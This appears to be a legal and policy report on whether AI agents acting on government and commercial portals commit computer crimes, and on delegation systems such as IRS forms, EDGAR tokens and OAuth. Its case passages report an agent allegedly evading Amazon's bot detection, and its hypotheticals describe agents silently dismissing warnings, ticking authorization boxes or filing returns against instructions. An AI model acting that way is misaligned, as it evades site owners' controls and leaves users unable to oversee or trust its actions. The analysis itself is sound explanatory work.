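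In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles to sell employers predictions about which workers might quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages anyone can open, since no one needs permission to view them. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would help defend an agent that reads an agency's public web pages, but it is much less helpful for one that logs in.

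### What prosecutors say they will charge

The Justice Department's current charging policy appears to date from May 2022. Under it, prosecutors do not charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. They ask whether the person entered an area that the computer itself keeps separate, such as a locked folder or another user's account, and that the person was never allowed to enter. A resident whose only violation is letting an agent fill in a form on Login.gov should therefore be safe from prosecution.

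For access "without authorization," the policy requires that nobody with the power to grant permission had done so, and that the defendant knew the relevant facts. Under the policy, an explicit written revocation ends permission if the defendant received and understood it, which resembles the rule in *Power Ventures*.

The department can change this policy without Congress's approval, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It also does not bind an agency or company that brings a civil suit. The policy gave Perplexity no protection in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which was a civil suit, but the judges had the criminal consequences in mind throughout.

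### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, described how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. The browser on the user's computer, rather than Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their own devices.

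Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterward. The technical dispute was over Comet's user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. A string that revealed the agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification and of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon also complained that Comet offered customers no way to add a product to an existing delivery, an issue that has little to do with hacking.

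Amazon sued Perplexity in November. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleged that it first detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released new versions of the browser to avoid detection. On appeal, the parties still disputed whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after Amazon's first successful block.

### The injunction of March 9, 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco called it a close question but sided with Amazon. She found it likely that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and she read *Power Ventures* to mean that the users' permission was not enough. She barred Perplexity from using the Assistant in customers' Amazon accounts. Jones Day reported that the order also required the destruction of data.

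*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, complained that the judge's opinion "totally ignored" that Comet was an AI agent acting for a user. The order never took practical effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17 for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

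### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity argued that access means gaining entry to a computer, and that none of its computers had ever contacted Amazon's. Amazon's pages went first to the user's machine, and screenshots then went to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of accessing the store's computers.

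Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, whereas Perplexity's servers directed each step, so Perplexity was acting. A shopper might know only that they had asked for toilet paper, while software in a data center chose the pages and the product. This was Amazon's best argument, and it interested at least one judge. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

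The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. It argued that news organizations need to control access to their content to survive, and that entering a site despite a ban on AI agents violates the CFAA.

The civil liberties groups were more worried about what else Amazon's theory would outlaw. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The Knight Institute explained that journalists and researchers often study online platforms with tools that volunteers let into their own accounts. If a platform's objection overrode the volunteer's consent, the platform could use a hacking law to threaten the people investigating it.

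The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, focused on the engineering in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The brief explained which computer contacted which and concluded that Perplexity's servers never directly contacted Amazon's. The court later quoted this explanation at length and said it described the system "most clearly."

### The user accessed Amazon

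On August 4, 2026, the three judges threw out the injunction. Smith began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it could not be the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon. Smith answered that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

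The judge distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook. He also did not rely fully on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision that favored a browser extension. That extension passively copied data Facebook had already sent to users, whereas the Assistant also clicked. He did not cite *Nosal II*. Because he had decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon, he did not have to decide whether it had authorization, and Amazon's warnings did not affect his analysis.

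Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so Perplexity could benefit from the rule even though nobody had charged it with a crime. Smith added that if Perplexity's access were illegal, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting for asking it to shop, and he doubted that Congress had intended that result.

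The court reached the same result under California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly but still depends on who caused the access. It also found only weak evidence that the Assistant was harming Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert identified involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

The court ended its opinion by limiting the holding to "access" under the CFAA, this product and the evidence then before it. It left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entry. It did not decide tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but noted that the court had not overruled *Power Ventures*.

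In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asked where users stand legally if they are the ones who access the site. The judges wanted to protect users from liability as Perplexity's helpers, but their reasoning makes users the principal actors. That may not matter much on Amazon, which has little reason to sue its own customers. But a government agency that thinks a resident has misused a portal may be more willing to take legal action.

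### What has happened since

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Amazon argued that website owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems," as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

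Amazon then changed its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. This is still only an allegation, but if Amazon can prove that those servers contact its own, it will have the kind of different evidence that Smith said might change the answer.

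The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse. A popup warned users that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, though Meta says the agent never sees passwords. Constantin observed that both of Amazon's moves relied less on hacking law than on contract law, which is where the August ruling had steered the company.

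### Applying the law to a government portal

Whether using an agent on a government portal is a computer crime depends on where the agent runs and whom the agency has told to stop. The table gives the likely legal position in the Ninth Circuit, assuming the person is filing honestly.

| Situation | Account holder | Agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in the user's own browser | Has authorization, and breaking a ban on automation is probably not enough to lose it | Probably does not access the portal |
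| The agent works from the provider's servers, and the agency has sent no notice | Same as above | May access the portal, but can point to the user's permission |
| The agent works from the provider's servers after the agency told the provider to stop | Depends on what the agency told the user | At serious risk |
| The agency has closed the user's account, and the user gets back in with someone else's login | At serious risk, with or without an agent | At risk if it knew and helped |

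A resident might sign in to a state benefits portal and let an agent in their browser complete the application. Claude in Chrome works roughly this way. Under *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the resident is the one accessing the portal, and the agent is their tool. The agency issued the account to the resident, so they have permission to use the portal, and the records they see are their own.

If a portal's terms ban automated access, as Login.gov's do, a prosecutor could argue that the agency permitted only manual access, so an automated login had no permission at all. *Van Buren* did not rule out this argument. *Power Ventures* did for the Ninth Circuit, where it held that a breach of terms is not enough by itself to establish liability, and Justice Department policy discourages the charge nationwide. The argument would also make suspects of people who use saved passwords, the kind of result the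 rule of lenity is meant to avoid.

The resident's position worsens if the agent defeats a technical barrier, such as a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Solving the puzzle does more than break a written rule, since the puzzle looks like one of *Van Buren*'s gates. Even then, the resident could reply that they could have opened the gate themselves and that it was there to stop strangers. The IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* made a similar point about Comet: "the authorized account holder opened the gate for the AI."

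### When the agent opens the wrong file

An agent might also reach parts of a system that its user has no right to access. Suppose a resident asks an agent to find out why a claim is late. The agent replaces the claim number in the web address with the next one and gets a neighbor's medical records. If the resident had done this on purpose, prosecutors would have a strong case that the resident exceeded authorized access. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over a script that collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T in a similar way. An appeals court later overturned the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

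The resident in this example did not intend the intrusion, and the CFAA requires intent. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the Amazon hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to decide, because it answered that the Assistant is a tool. But if the tool cannot commit the offense and neither the user nor the provider intended the intrusion, perhaps nobody has committed a crime, and the neighbor would have to rely on privacy or tort law. A user who sees what the agent is doing and tells it to keep going does have the required intent.

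### Agents on the provider's servers

With Muse and OpenAI's cloud browser, the provider's own machines contact the portal, so the fact that decided the Amazon case doesn't apply to them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded from that case that providers should avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools use. Ropes & Gray gave similar advice.

A provider could still argue that the user is the one who accesses the portal. Goldman compared the problem to the *Cablevision* case, in which a court decided that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the recorders belonged to the company and sat in its building. By that logic, a taxpayer who tells a cloud agent to download last year's tax record has accessed the record, wherever the browser runs. The argument is harder to make when an agent works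 for days on one vague instruction, because the user may not know which portals it has visited.

If the provider does access the portal, the next issue is whether the user's permission is enough. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) proposes applying the rule for house keys to passwords. Someone who uses another person's password would have authorization only when acting as that person's agent, in the legal sense. Similarly, an employee given a key to feed the owner's pets may use it for that but not for other errands. On this test, a provider acts within the resident's permission when it files the resident's claim, but not when it uses the open session to gather data for its own purposes.

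Kerr's test is his view of how courts should read the statute, but *Nosal II* and *Power Ventures* give the computer's owner more power than he would. Under those cases, a user may still be able to lend access before the owner objects. A portal owner who limits each account to one human being has objected to everyone in general terms, but probably not as directly as *Power Ventures* required.

Under the rulings, a provider lowers its legal risk by running the agent in the user's own browser, where an agency's portal is least able to detect it. OpenAI's cloud browser, which identifies itself to websites, carries the greater risk under the CFAA.

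### What a notice to stop would do

An agency that wants to use the CFAA against a cloud provider should send the provider a letter. The letter would need to name the portal and clearly withdraw permission to access it. If the provider continued, and especially if it switched network addresses to get around a block, its conduct would closely resemble that in Power Ventures. The provider might argue that its users were the ones who accessed the portal, but that argument is untested and the precedent against it remains in force.

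The same letter to a company like Perplexity might have no effect under the CFAA, at least while the August ruling stands. Perplexity received two warnings and still won because, under that ruling, it had not accessed the computers and so did not need permission.

A notice to the account holder has a different effect. If the agency closes the account and the resident gets back in through a relative's login, whether personally or by sending an agent, the resident resembles the former employees in *Nosal II*. If the agency instead leaves the account open but tells the resident to stop using agents, the resident still has permission to enter, and the notice looks more like a restated term of use. The law here is uncertain because *Power Ventures* involved an outsider with no permission of its own.

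The resident also has to know about the notice. A portal could show a warning like Amazon's, but an agent operating the page might dismiss it and continue without telling the resident. The resident would then have a good defense to the charge of intentionally entering without permission. A mailed letter would be better evidence that the resident knew.

### The patent office's warning

The patent office warns that misusing its systems through AI tools can violate the CFAA. This warning is strongest when an agent opens confidential applications that its user has no right to see. Other people's unpublished applications are off-limits in the sense *Van Buren* described, and a user who deliberately uses an agent to open them could be charged with exceeding authorized access.

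The warning is weaker for an agent that makes too many searches, because some of the office's databases are open to everyone, and *hiQ* suggests that reading them requires no authorization. Traffic heavy enough to disable a system could still violate the CFAA's separate provision on damage to computers. An agent that types its user's signature breaks the office's signature rule but isn't hacking, because the user was authorized to use the account.

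### Other courts may disagree

Only the Ninth Circuit and the trial courts within it have to follow *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Login.gov's operator is based in Washington, D.C., and the patent office in Virginia, both outside the Ninth Circuit, and people across the country use their portals. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, read the statute narrowly even before *Van Buren*, in a 2012 case about an employee who took files to a competitor.

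Other courts have given website owners more power. In 2003 the First Circuit suggested that an owner could make access unauthorized by posting an explicit statement on the site. *Van Buren* makes that view harder to defend but does not clearly reject it. In 2024 a federal jury in Delaware found that the travel company Booking.com had violated the CFAA by using other firms to get fares from a part of Ryanair's website that required a login. A judge set the verdict aside in 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in losses, so the outcome did not depend on who had accessed the site.

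### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British law would avoid some of the argument over who "accessed" a portal. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Someone who starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function, and so, arguably, does a provider whose servers run it. Authorization depends on consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. The House of Lords considered that phrase in 1999, in a case about an American Express employee who opened customer accounts outside her assigned work, and seems to have had in mind kinds of access such as copying or altering data. That reading would weaken the argument, which a prosecutor might make, that a tax office consents to manual access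 but not to automated access. A taxpayer who honestly believes that an agent may use their account lacks the knowledge the offense requires, though that belief would be hard to maintain after a direct warning from the tax office. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

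## How do governments already let one party act for another?

Several government systems already record both a person and whoever acts for that person. Federal courts give paralegals their own logins, and the IRS keeps a register of taxpayers' representatives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets companies authorize other firms to file for them and connect their own software. An AI agent cannot be the named representative in most of these systems, because the role is open only to humans or licensed professionals. But an agent's provider could already ask to receive a customer's tax records in its own name, and the SEC and the Australian tax office both accept filings from software.

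| System | Who may act | What the record shows | What keeps an AI agent from enrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court filing agent | An individual working for a lawyer or trustee | The lawyer on the public docket, the filing agent in an internal log | The role is for individuals |
| IRS power of attorney | An individual eligible to practice before the IRS | The representative, tax matters and years | It has no license or other qualifying status |
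| IRS information authorization | Any person or organization | The recipient, tax types and years | Software is not a legal person, but the provider could enroll |
| SEC's EDGAR Next | Individuals with their own logins, including staff of other firms | The individual behind each filing | No role or field for an AI agent, though software may submit filings |
| Australia's business register | People with a checked identity, and business software | The authorized people and the software credential's activity | The identity check, but only for the roles people hold |

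### A paralegal's own login to the federal courts

Paralegals used to file through a lawyer's own login or a duplicate account, because the courts' filing system, CM/ECF, could not link several users to one lawyer. *Filing Agents*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico, describes the filing agent role that replaced this arrangement.

To file for a lawyer, a paralegal first registers with PACER as a non-attorney filer and asks the court for filing access. The lawyer then finds the paralegal's name in CM/ECF's account settings and links the two accounts. When the paralegal logs in, the menu bar shows which lawyer they are filing for, and a paralegal who works for several lawyers can switch between them. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nebraska requires every filing agent to have their own PACER account.

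The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada requires a filing agent to be an individual, according to its *Filing Agents* page. Only lawyers and trustees can have one, so people who represent themselves cannot. According to PACER's *Non-attorney Filers for CM/ECF*, some courts accept only certain kinds of non-attorney filers, and others accept none.

A filing agent starts with the lawyer's filing permissions but cannot pay fees until the lawyer allows it. *Using Filing Agents* (2021), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon, says a filing agent can never have more permissions than the lawyer. New Mexico also bars filing agents from sealed documents. The lawyer can narrow the permissions further, but in New Mexico only by kind of action, such as uploading proposed orders, and not by case, so a filing agent could still file a motion in the wrong case.

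The lawyer ends the arrangement by unticking a box beside the filing agent's name. This removes only the link between the two accounts, so the paralegal can keep filing for other lawyers. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *CM/ECF Administrative Procedures* tells lawyers to set up this access instead of sharing a password, and to remove it when an employee leaves.

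The public sees only the lawyer's name on the docket, but the lawyer can open a transaction log of each filing agent's entries. New Mexico treats use of the filing agent's login as the lawyer's signature, so the lawyer is as responsible as if they had filed the paper personally.

Most of this would suit an AI agent well. The log would separate its filings from the lawyer's, and the lawyer could cut off its access without changing a password. The court's notices would go to the lawyer, not the agent, unless the lawyer added the agent's address. But a filing agent must be an individual, and the registration process is designed for people. The courts could probably change both without new legislation, though they might choose to exclude software, as the patent office did when it barred practitioners from sponsoring AI tools as support staff.

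A law firm might instead let an AI agent use a paralegal's login. This would also be impersonation, since the log would attribute the agent's filings to the paralegal. But it would be less dangerous than lending the agent the lawyer's login, because the agent could not open sealed documents in a court like New Mexico's and could not pay fees without the lawyer's permission.

### Two IRS forms

A taxpayer who wants someone to deal with the IRS for them files Form 2848, a power of attorney. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021) require the representative to be an individual eligible to practice before the agency. Most are lawyers, accountants or enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS), but close relatives also qualify. Unlicensed return preparers can represent clients only in limited circumstances.

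The taxpayer must list the type of tax, the tax form and the years covered. The IRS sends back any authorization that says "all years" or "all taxes," and it will not record authority for tax years more than three years ahead. Within those limits, the representative can see the taxpayer's confidential records and do nearly everything the taxpayer could do. The taxpayer can rule out particular acts, and the representative may never cash the taxpayer's refund check or direct the money into their own account.

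Signing an income tax return for someone else needs separate permission. The IRS allows it only if the taxpayer is ill or injured, will be out of the country for at least 60 days before the deadline, or has convinced the agency of another good reason. The taxpayer can appoint an "agent" to sign, but the instructions define the agent as a person. Someone whose disability prevents them from signing could therefore appoint a neighbor, but not the AI agent that prepared the return.

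The IRS records these powers in its Centralized Authorization File, where its employees can check what a representative may do. The file does not log each action the representative takes. To revoke a power of attorney on paper, the taxpayer writes "REVOKE" across the first page, signs and dates it, and mails or faxes it to the IRS. A new power of attorney for the same matter generally cancels the old one. The IRS warns that appointing a representative does not relieve taxpayers of their obligations.

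Taxpayers and professionals can now do much of this online. A tax professional sends a request, and the taxpayer logs in, ticks a box and submits it. The IRS processes most of these authorizations immediately. According to the IRS's *New for tax professional businesses*, the professional sees only the forms and periods the taxpayer approved, and can withdraw with immediate effect. The IRS (2026) extended the service to accounting firms and other tax businesses in February. A firm's designated representative can specify which employees may act under the firm's authorization number, according to the IRS's *Tax Pro Account is a useful tool for tax pros*.

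An AI agent with access to the taxpayer's IRS account could also tick the approval box. Because the delegation system relies on the login to establish who is approving, the authorization would look valid to the agency even if the taxpayer had never heard of the representative.

Form 8821 grants much less power. It lets someone receive a taxpayer's confidential information but not speak for the taxpayer, sign agreements or argue a case. The IRS is also far less strict about who can be named. Its *Instructions for Form 8821* (2021) allows "any individual, corporation, firm, organization, or partnership," with no license required. The taxpayer must again list the types of tax and the years, and can revoke the authorization in much the same way.

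A taxpayer cannot name an AI agent on Form 8821 because it is not a person or an organization, but can name the company that provides it. The IRS would then know that the company had access to, for example, the taxpayer's 2024 and 2025 income tax records. The form has a box for retrieving records through privately owned software companies, which the IRS calls Intermediate Service Providers. An agent that only needs last year's figures could get them this way without the taxpayer's password.

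The provider would take on duties that it avoids when its agent logs in as the taxpayer. If someone who receives records under Form 8821 uses them for another purpose or passes them on without express permission, the taxpayer can seek penalties in court. If one company provides the agent and another runs the underlying model, sending the records to the second company might count as passing them on.

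Enrolling customers would also take work. If a customer signs Form 8821 electronically from home and the provider submits it, the provider must normally inspect the customer's photo ID, compare it with a selfie or video call, and check the details against a second document. These checks are routine for a bank, but they would slow down a consumer app with millions of users. The form also would not let the provider file anything.

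Form 2848 would be harder to adapt for AI agents. A representative needs a license, a family tie or another recognized relationship with the taxpayer, and must sign a declaration of that status. These requirements ensure that the representative is someone the IRS can discipline, or at least someone the taxpayer knows, and an AI agent would be neither even if the form had a box for it.

### Filing with the SEC through software

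The SEC accommodates software more than the courts or the IRS do. Companies, investment funds and corporate insiders file their disclosures through its EDGAR system. They used to log in with codes issued to each filer, which employees and outside filing firms could share. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) replaced that system with EDGAR Next, which gives each person a separate login. According to the SEC's *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026), the old passwords and passphrases stopped working on December 19, 2025.

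A company that wants an outside firm to file its reports with the SEC through EDGAR must first have at least two account administrators, each with a personal Login.gov account. An individual filer needs only one administrator. The company's administrators can appoint up to 500 users to file for it, according to the SEC's *Understand EDGAR Next Roles*. To authorize the outside firm, an administrator selects the firm's own EDGAR account and sends an invitation, which one of the firm's administrators must accept. The firm then chooses which of its employees may file for the company.

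The outside firm cannot change the client's list of authorized people or pass its authority on to a third firm. The client can cancel the arrangement at any time without the firm's agreement, according to the SEC's *Understand and Manage Delegation* (2024). Every filer must confirm once a year that everyone on its list still has permission.

The client cannot limit the firm to particular forms. One commenter on the proposal wanted a company to be able to let an outsider file automated reports of insiders' trades but not the annual report. The SEC declined, partly because EDGAR accepts 525 types of submission. The SEC instead relies on notifying the client's administrators when the firm files something, so that they can cancel the firm's access and take other corrective action, though investors may already have read the filing by then.

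Software connects through a separate channel that uses two access tokens. The first identifies the filing organization and lasts up to a year. The second identifies an individual and lasts 30 days. That person has to log in with a second factor to create it. The software presents both tokens with each filing, so nobody needs to log in each time. A small company can use its filing firm's connection and organization token, but the employee who submits the filing still needs a personal token.

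Commenters asked the SEC for tokens that would represent a whole organization, or for permission to use a token belonging to an employee of the software company. The SEC refused both requests because it wanted to identify the individual making each filing. It also refused to let tokens renew automatically. The commenter who asked for organization-wide tokens predicted that organizations would share personal tokens, which would defeat the purpose of tying them to individuals. The SEC agreed that sharing would compromise security and said it expected filers to follow the rules.

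An AI agent could use this channel now. In its *EDGAR Filer Manual* (2025), the SEC prohibits sharing a login with "other individuals" but expects people to give their tokens to software. A compliance officer could log in once a month, create a token and let an agent submit filings until the token expired. The agent would never have to use Login.gov, whose rules ban automated access. EDGAR would identify the officer but would not record whether the officer had read the filing or an AI agent had written and submitted it unprompted. Adding a field for that information would fill most of the gap.

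An AI agent could not properly become an EDGAR "user" in its own right, because the SEC reserves that role for individuals. But to use Login.gov for EDGAR, a person needs only an email address, a password and a second factor, not a passport or driver's license. An agent with its own email address could probably complete those steps, although doing so would break Login.gov's rules. The SEC requires a notarized signature from someone with legal authority over a new filer's account, but not from every user. The reliability of EDGAR's records of who filed therefore depends on each company's checks on its own people.

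Under these arrangements, the company remains responsible for its disclosures, rather than its filing firm's software. The SEC warns that a false statement in a filing may be a crime, and that it can cut off a filer's access if it believes the filer has made an unauthorized submission.

### Registers in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Relationship Authorisation Manager (RAM) records who may act for a business when it deals with the government online. A "principal authority," such as a company director, first proves their identity through the government's myID app and links that identity to the business. According to the Australian Taxation Office, they can then authorize employees or others, who must each accept the request. The Australian Department of Education says the principal authority can also appoint an administrator to create, change and revoke authorizations.

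Business software gets a machine credential, a digital certificate that identifies it to government systems. According to Relationship Authorisation Manager's *Who needs a machine credential* (2025), a business needs one if software on its own computers sends information directly to an agency. A cloud accounting software company can install the credential on its server for its customers to use. The SEC, by contrast, does not accept a software company's token in place of the individual's.

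The Australian Taxation Office's *Machine to Machine (M2M) authentication solution* makes a named person responsible for using a machine credential properly and keeping it safe. Administrators can view or export a history of machine credential activity, according to Relationship Authorisation Manager's *Manage machine credentials* (2025). An AI agent built into compatible software could lodge forms through this channel. The tax office would know that the forms came from software, but not necessarily that an AI model had chosen the figures.

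Giving such an agent the credential with its default settings would be risky. A new credential has full permissions, and the Australian Taxation Office's *Notifying the ATO of your software service ID* requires a test lodgment through the software before the business can restrict them. A business would be wise to make that first lodgment itself before giving the agent access.

RAM is for businesses, so it does not help someone who wants an agent to claim a benefit through myGov. The Dutch service DigiD Machtigen lets a resident authorize a relative or friend to handle a particular matter, such as a tax return, and later withdraw the authorization. The helper logs in with their own DigiD, the national login, instead of borrowing the resident's. An AI agent cannot have its own DigiD because the government issues them to people with a citizen service number.

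### Sole control over a signature in the EU

European law makes it harder to lend a signature to an AI agent. Under Article 26 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, an "advanced" electronic signature must identify the signer, and the signer must be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing key under their "sole control." The signer must be a human being. A "qualified" signature is an advanced signature with further technical safeguards, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

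The regulation lets a signer keep sole control of a key that a specialist company stores, as long as only the signer can activate it. A taxpayer who has an AI agent prepare a form and then approves the signature on their phone has kept sole control. If the taxpayer instead gives the agent the PIN and lets it sign without approving each signature, someone could argue that the signature is no longer an advanced one.

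The taxpayer's opponent might answer that the agent is only a tool, like the phone. The wording of the test gives that argument some support. It requires that the signer *can* use the key under their sole control, which could refer to the security of the signing system rather than how carefully one person uses it. Even if the signature failed the test, a court could not reject it as evidence merely because it was electronic or was not a qualified signature. The dispute would then be about whether the taxpayer had authorized the signature.

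Companies have a more flexible option in the electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. Article 36 requires the key for an advanced seal to be under the company's "control," not its "sole control," so a business could more comfortably let an AI agent apply its seal to routine documents than an employee could lend the agent a personal signature. But a seal is not a person's declaration, so it would not satisfy a portal that requires a named individual to vouch for the contents.

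A 2024 amendment to eIDAS requires every EU country to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that lets people prove their identity, share official documents and create qualified signatures. The amended law recognizes that one person may represent another person or a company, so a wallet could identify both the representative and the represented party to a portal. The law has no such category for AI agents, and it requires that users alone control the sharing of their identity data.

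In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses and public bodies, with tools for managing who may act for them. An AI agent fits more naturally there, since the business would be the legal person and could limit what the software did. The wallet would offer little to someone with a single benefit claim and no company.

### When the government runs the agent

A government can avoid the question of whose login to use by providing its own agent. In September 2025, Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant on Diia, its national public services portal. Users ask for a service in a chat, and the assistant can both explain and arrange it. Its first service was an income certificate.

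Because the state runs both the assistant and the portal, the user does not have to give a password to an outside company, and the government can build the log and decide which services the assistant may use. The government would also have trouble blaming a mistake on an unknown provider. An income certificate is a fairly safe place to start, since the state already holds the data and the resident has little to declare. A benefits claim that relies on the resident to report their own income would again raise the question of who checked the answers.

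A government-run agent also has a conflict of interest. If a resident wants help finding every deduction they can claim or appealing a refused benefit, the agency on the other side would control the software providing it. People hire their own accountants and lawyers partly for this reason, and some will want their own AI agents too. A government that offers its own agent therefore still needs a way to let outside agents in.

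## Could an agent carry proof of its own limited authority?

An agent can carry proof of its limited authority if the agency builds a portal that accepts it. The proof can be a signed access token that identifies both the person and the agent, lists what the agent may do and expires at a set time. Most of the necessary standards already exist. But a token only shows that someone gave permission, not that anyone read the filing, and it is useless on a portal that can only be entered through a login page designed for people.

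### How OAuth works

OAuth is the standard that many websites use to give one company's software access to a person's account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. If the traveler gave the calendar company their airline password, the company could also cancel the flight.

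With OAuth, the calendar sends the traveler to the airline's own login page. The traveler signs in there and sees which permissions the calendar has requested. If the traveler agrees, the airline gives the calendar a one-time code, which the calendar exchanges for an access token. The calendar attaches the token to every request, and the airline checks it before releasing any data. The calendar never receives the traveler's password, and the traveler can cancel the token without changing the password.

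Each permission is a "scope," a short label that the airline defines, such as "read itineraries." If the token has no scope for canceling flights, the airline's software rejects any request to cancel one.

OAuth's designers wanted apps to keep their access while the user was offline. An access token may last only an hour, but the app often also gets a longer-lived token that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. This suits a calendar app, which does the same job every day, but an agent's instructions can change from one day to the next, so a permission from last month may no longer match what the user wants.

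Suppose a taxpayer connects an agent to a tax service on February 1 and approves a scope called "manage returns," which includes filing. On March 10 the taxpayer tells the agent to prepare this year's return but not to file it. That instruction exists only in the chat. The agent's token still allows filing, so if the agent files the return, the tax service will accept it and record that the agent had permission. The taxpayer could produce the chat history to show that the agent was told not to file, but only after the return was on file.

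### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth so that any service an agent contacts can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

Their design builds on OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth to handle identity. The user first logs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. The provider then issues a user identity token containing information about the person, as in many everyday logins.

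The user then registers the agent with the same provider, perhaps automatically during setup. This produces an agent identity token, which contains at least a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's capabilities and known limitations.

Finally, the user signs a delegation token that authorizes the agent to act. It contains a reference to each identity token, such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from the token's contents and changes if anyone alters them. An agent therefore can't attach one person's permission to another person's identity. The delegation token also contains the limits on the agent's authority, an expiry time and a way to check whether the user has revoked it.

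Because the user signs the delegation token, the agent provider cannot later widen the agent's authority without the user's knowledge. But most people do not have a digital signing key for this purpose, so an identity provider or wallet app would probably have to manage one for them.

The limits are harder to write. South and colleagues distinguish between tasks, such as "draft a financial report," and resources, such as a particular database. They recommend controlling resources first, because a service can list its databases but not everything a person might ask an agent to do. An AI model could turn the user's plain instructions into a strict list of permissions for the user to check. They concede that the model may misread the instructions and that the user may miss the mistake. For example, "do my taxes" might or might not include filing.

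### One token with two names

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard published in 2020, lets a single token identify both a user and an agent. The agent's software can send an authorization server one token for the user and another for itself. The server can return a new token with the user in the "subject" field and the agent in the "actor" field. If the new token has no actor field, the agent can pass for the user, which the standard calls impersonation.

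*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenID Connect. It recommends using the actor field to stop agents from impersonating users. Services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, which the paper calls "a black hole for accountability and forensics." With both the user's and the agent's names in the token, the log can record who gave permission and which agent acted. Tobin South led both this paper and the three-token proposal, so the paper's agreement with that proposal is not independent support.

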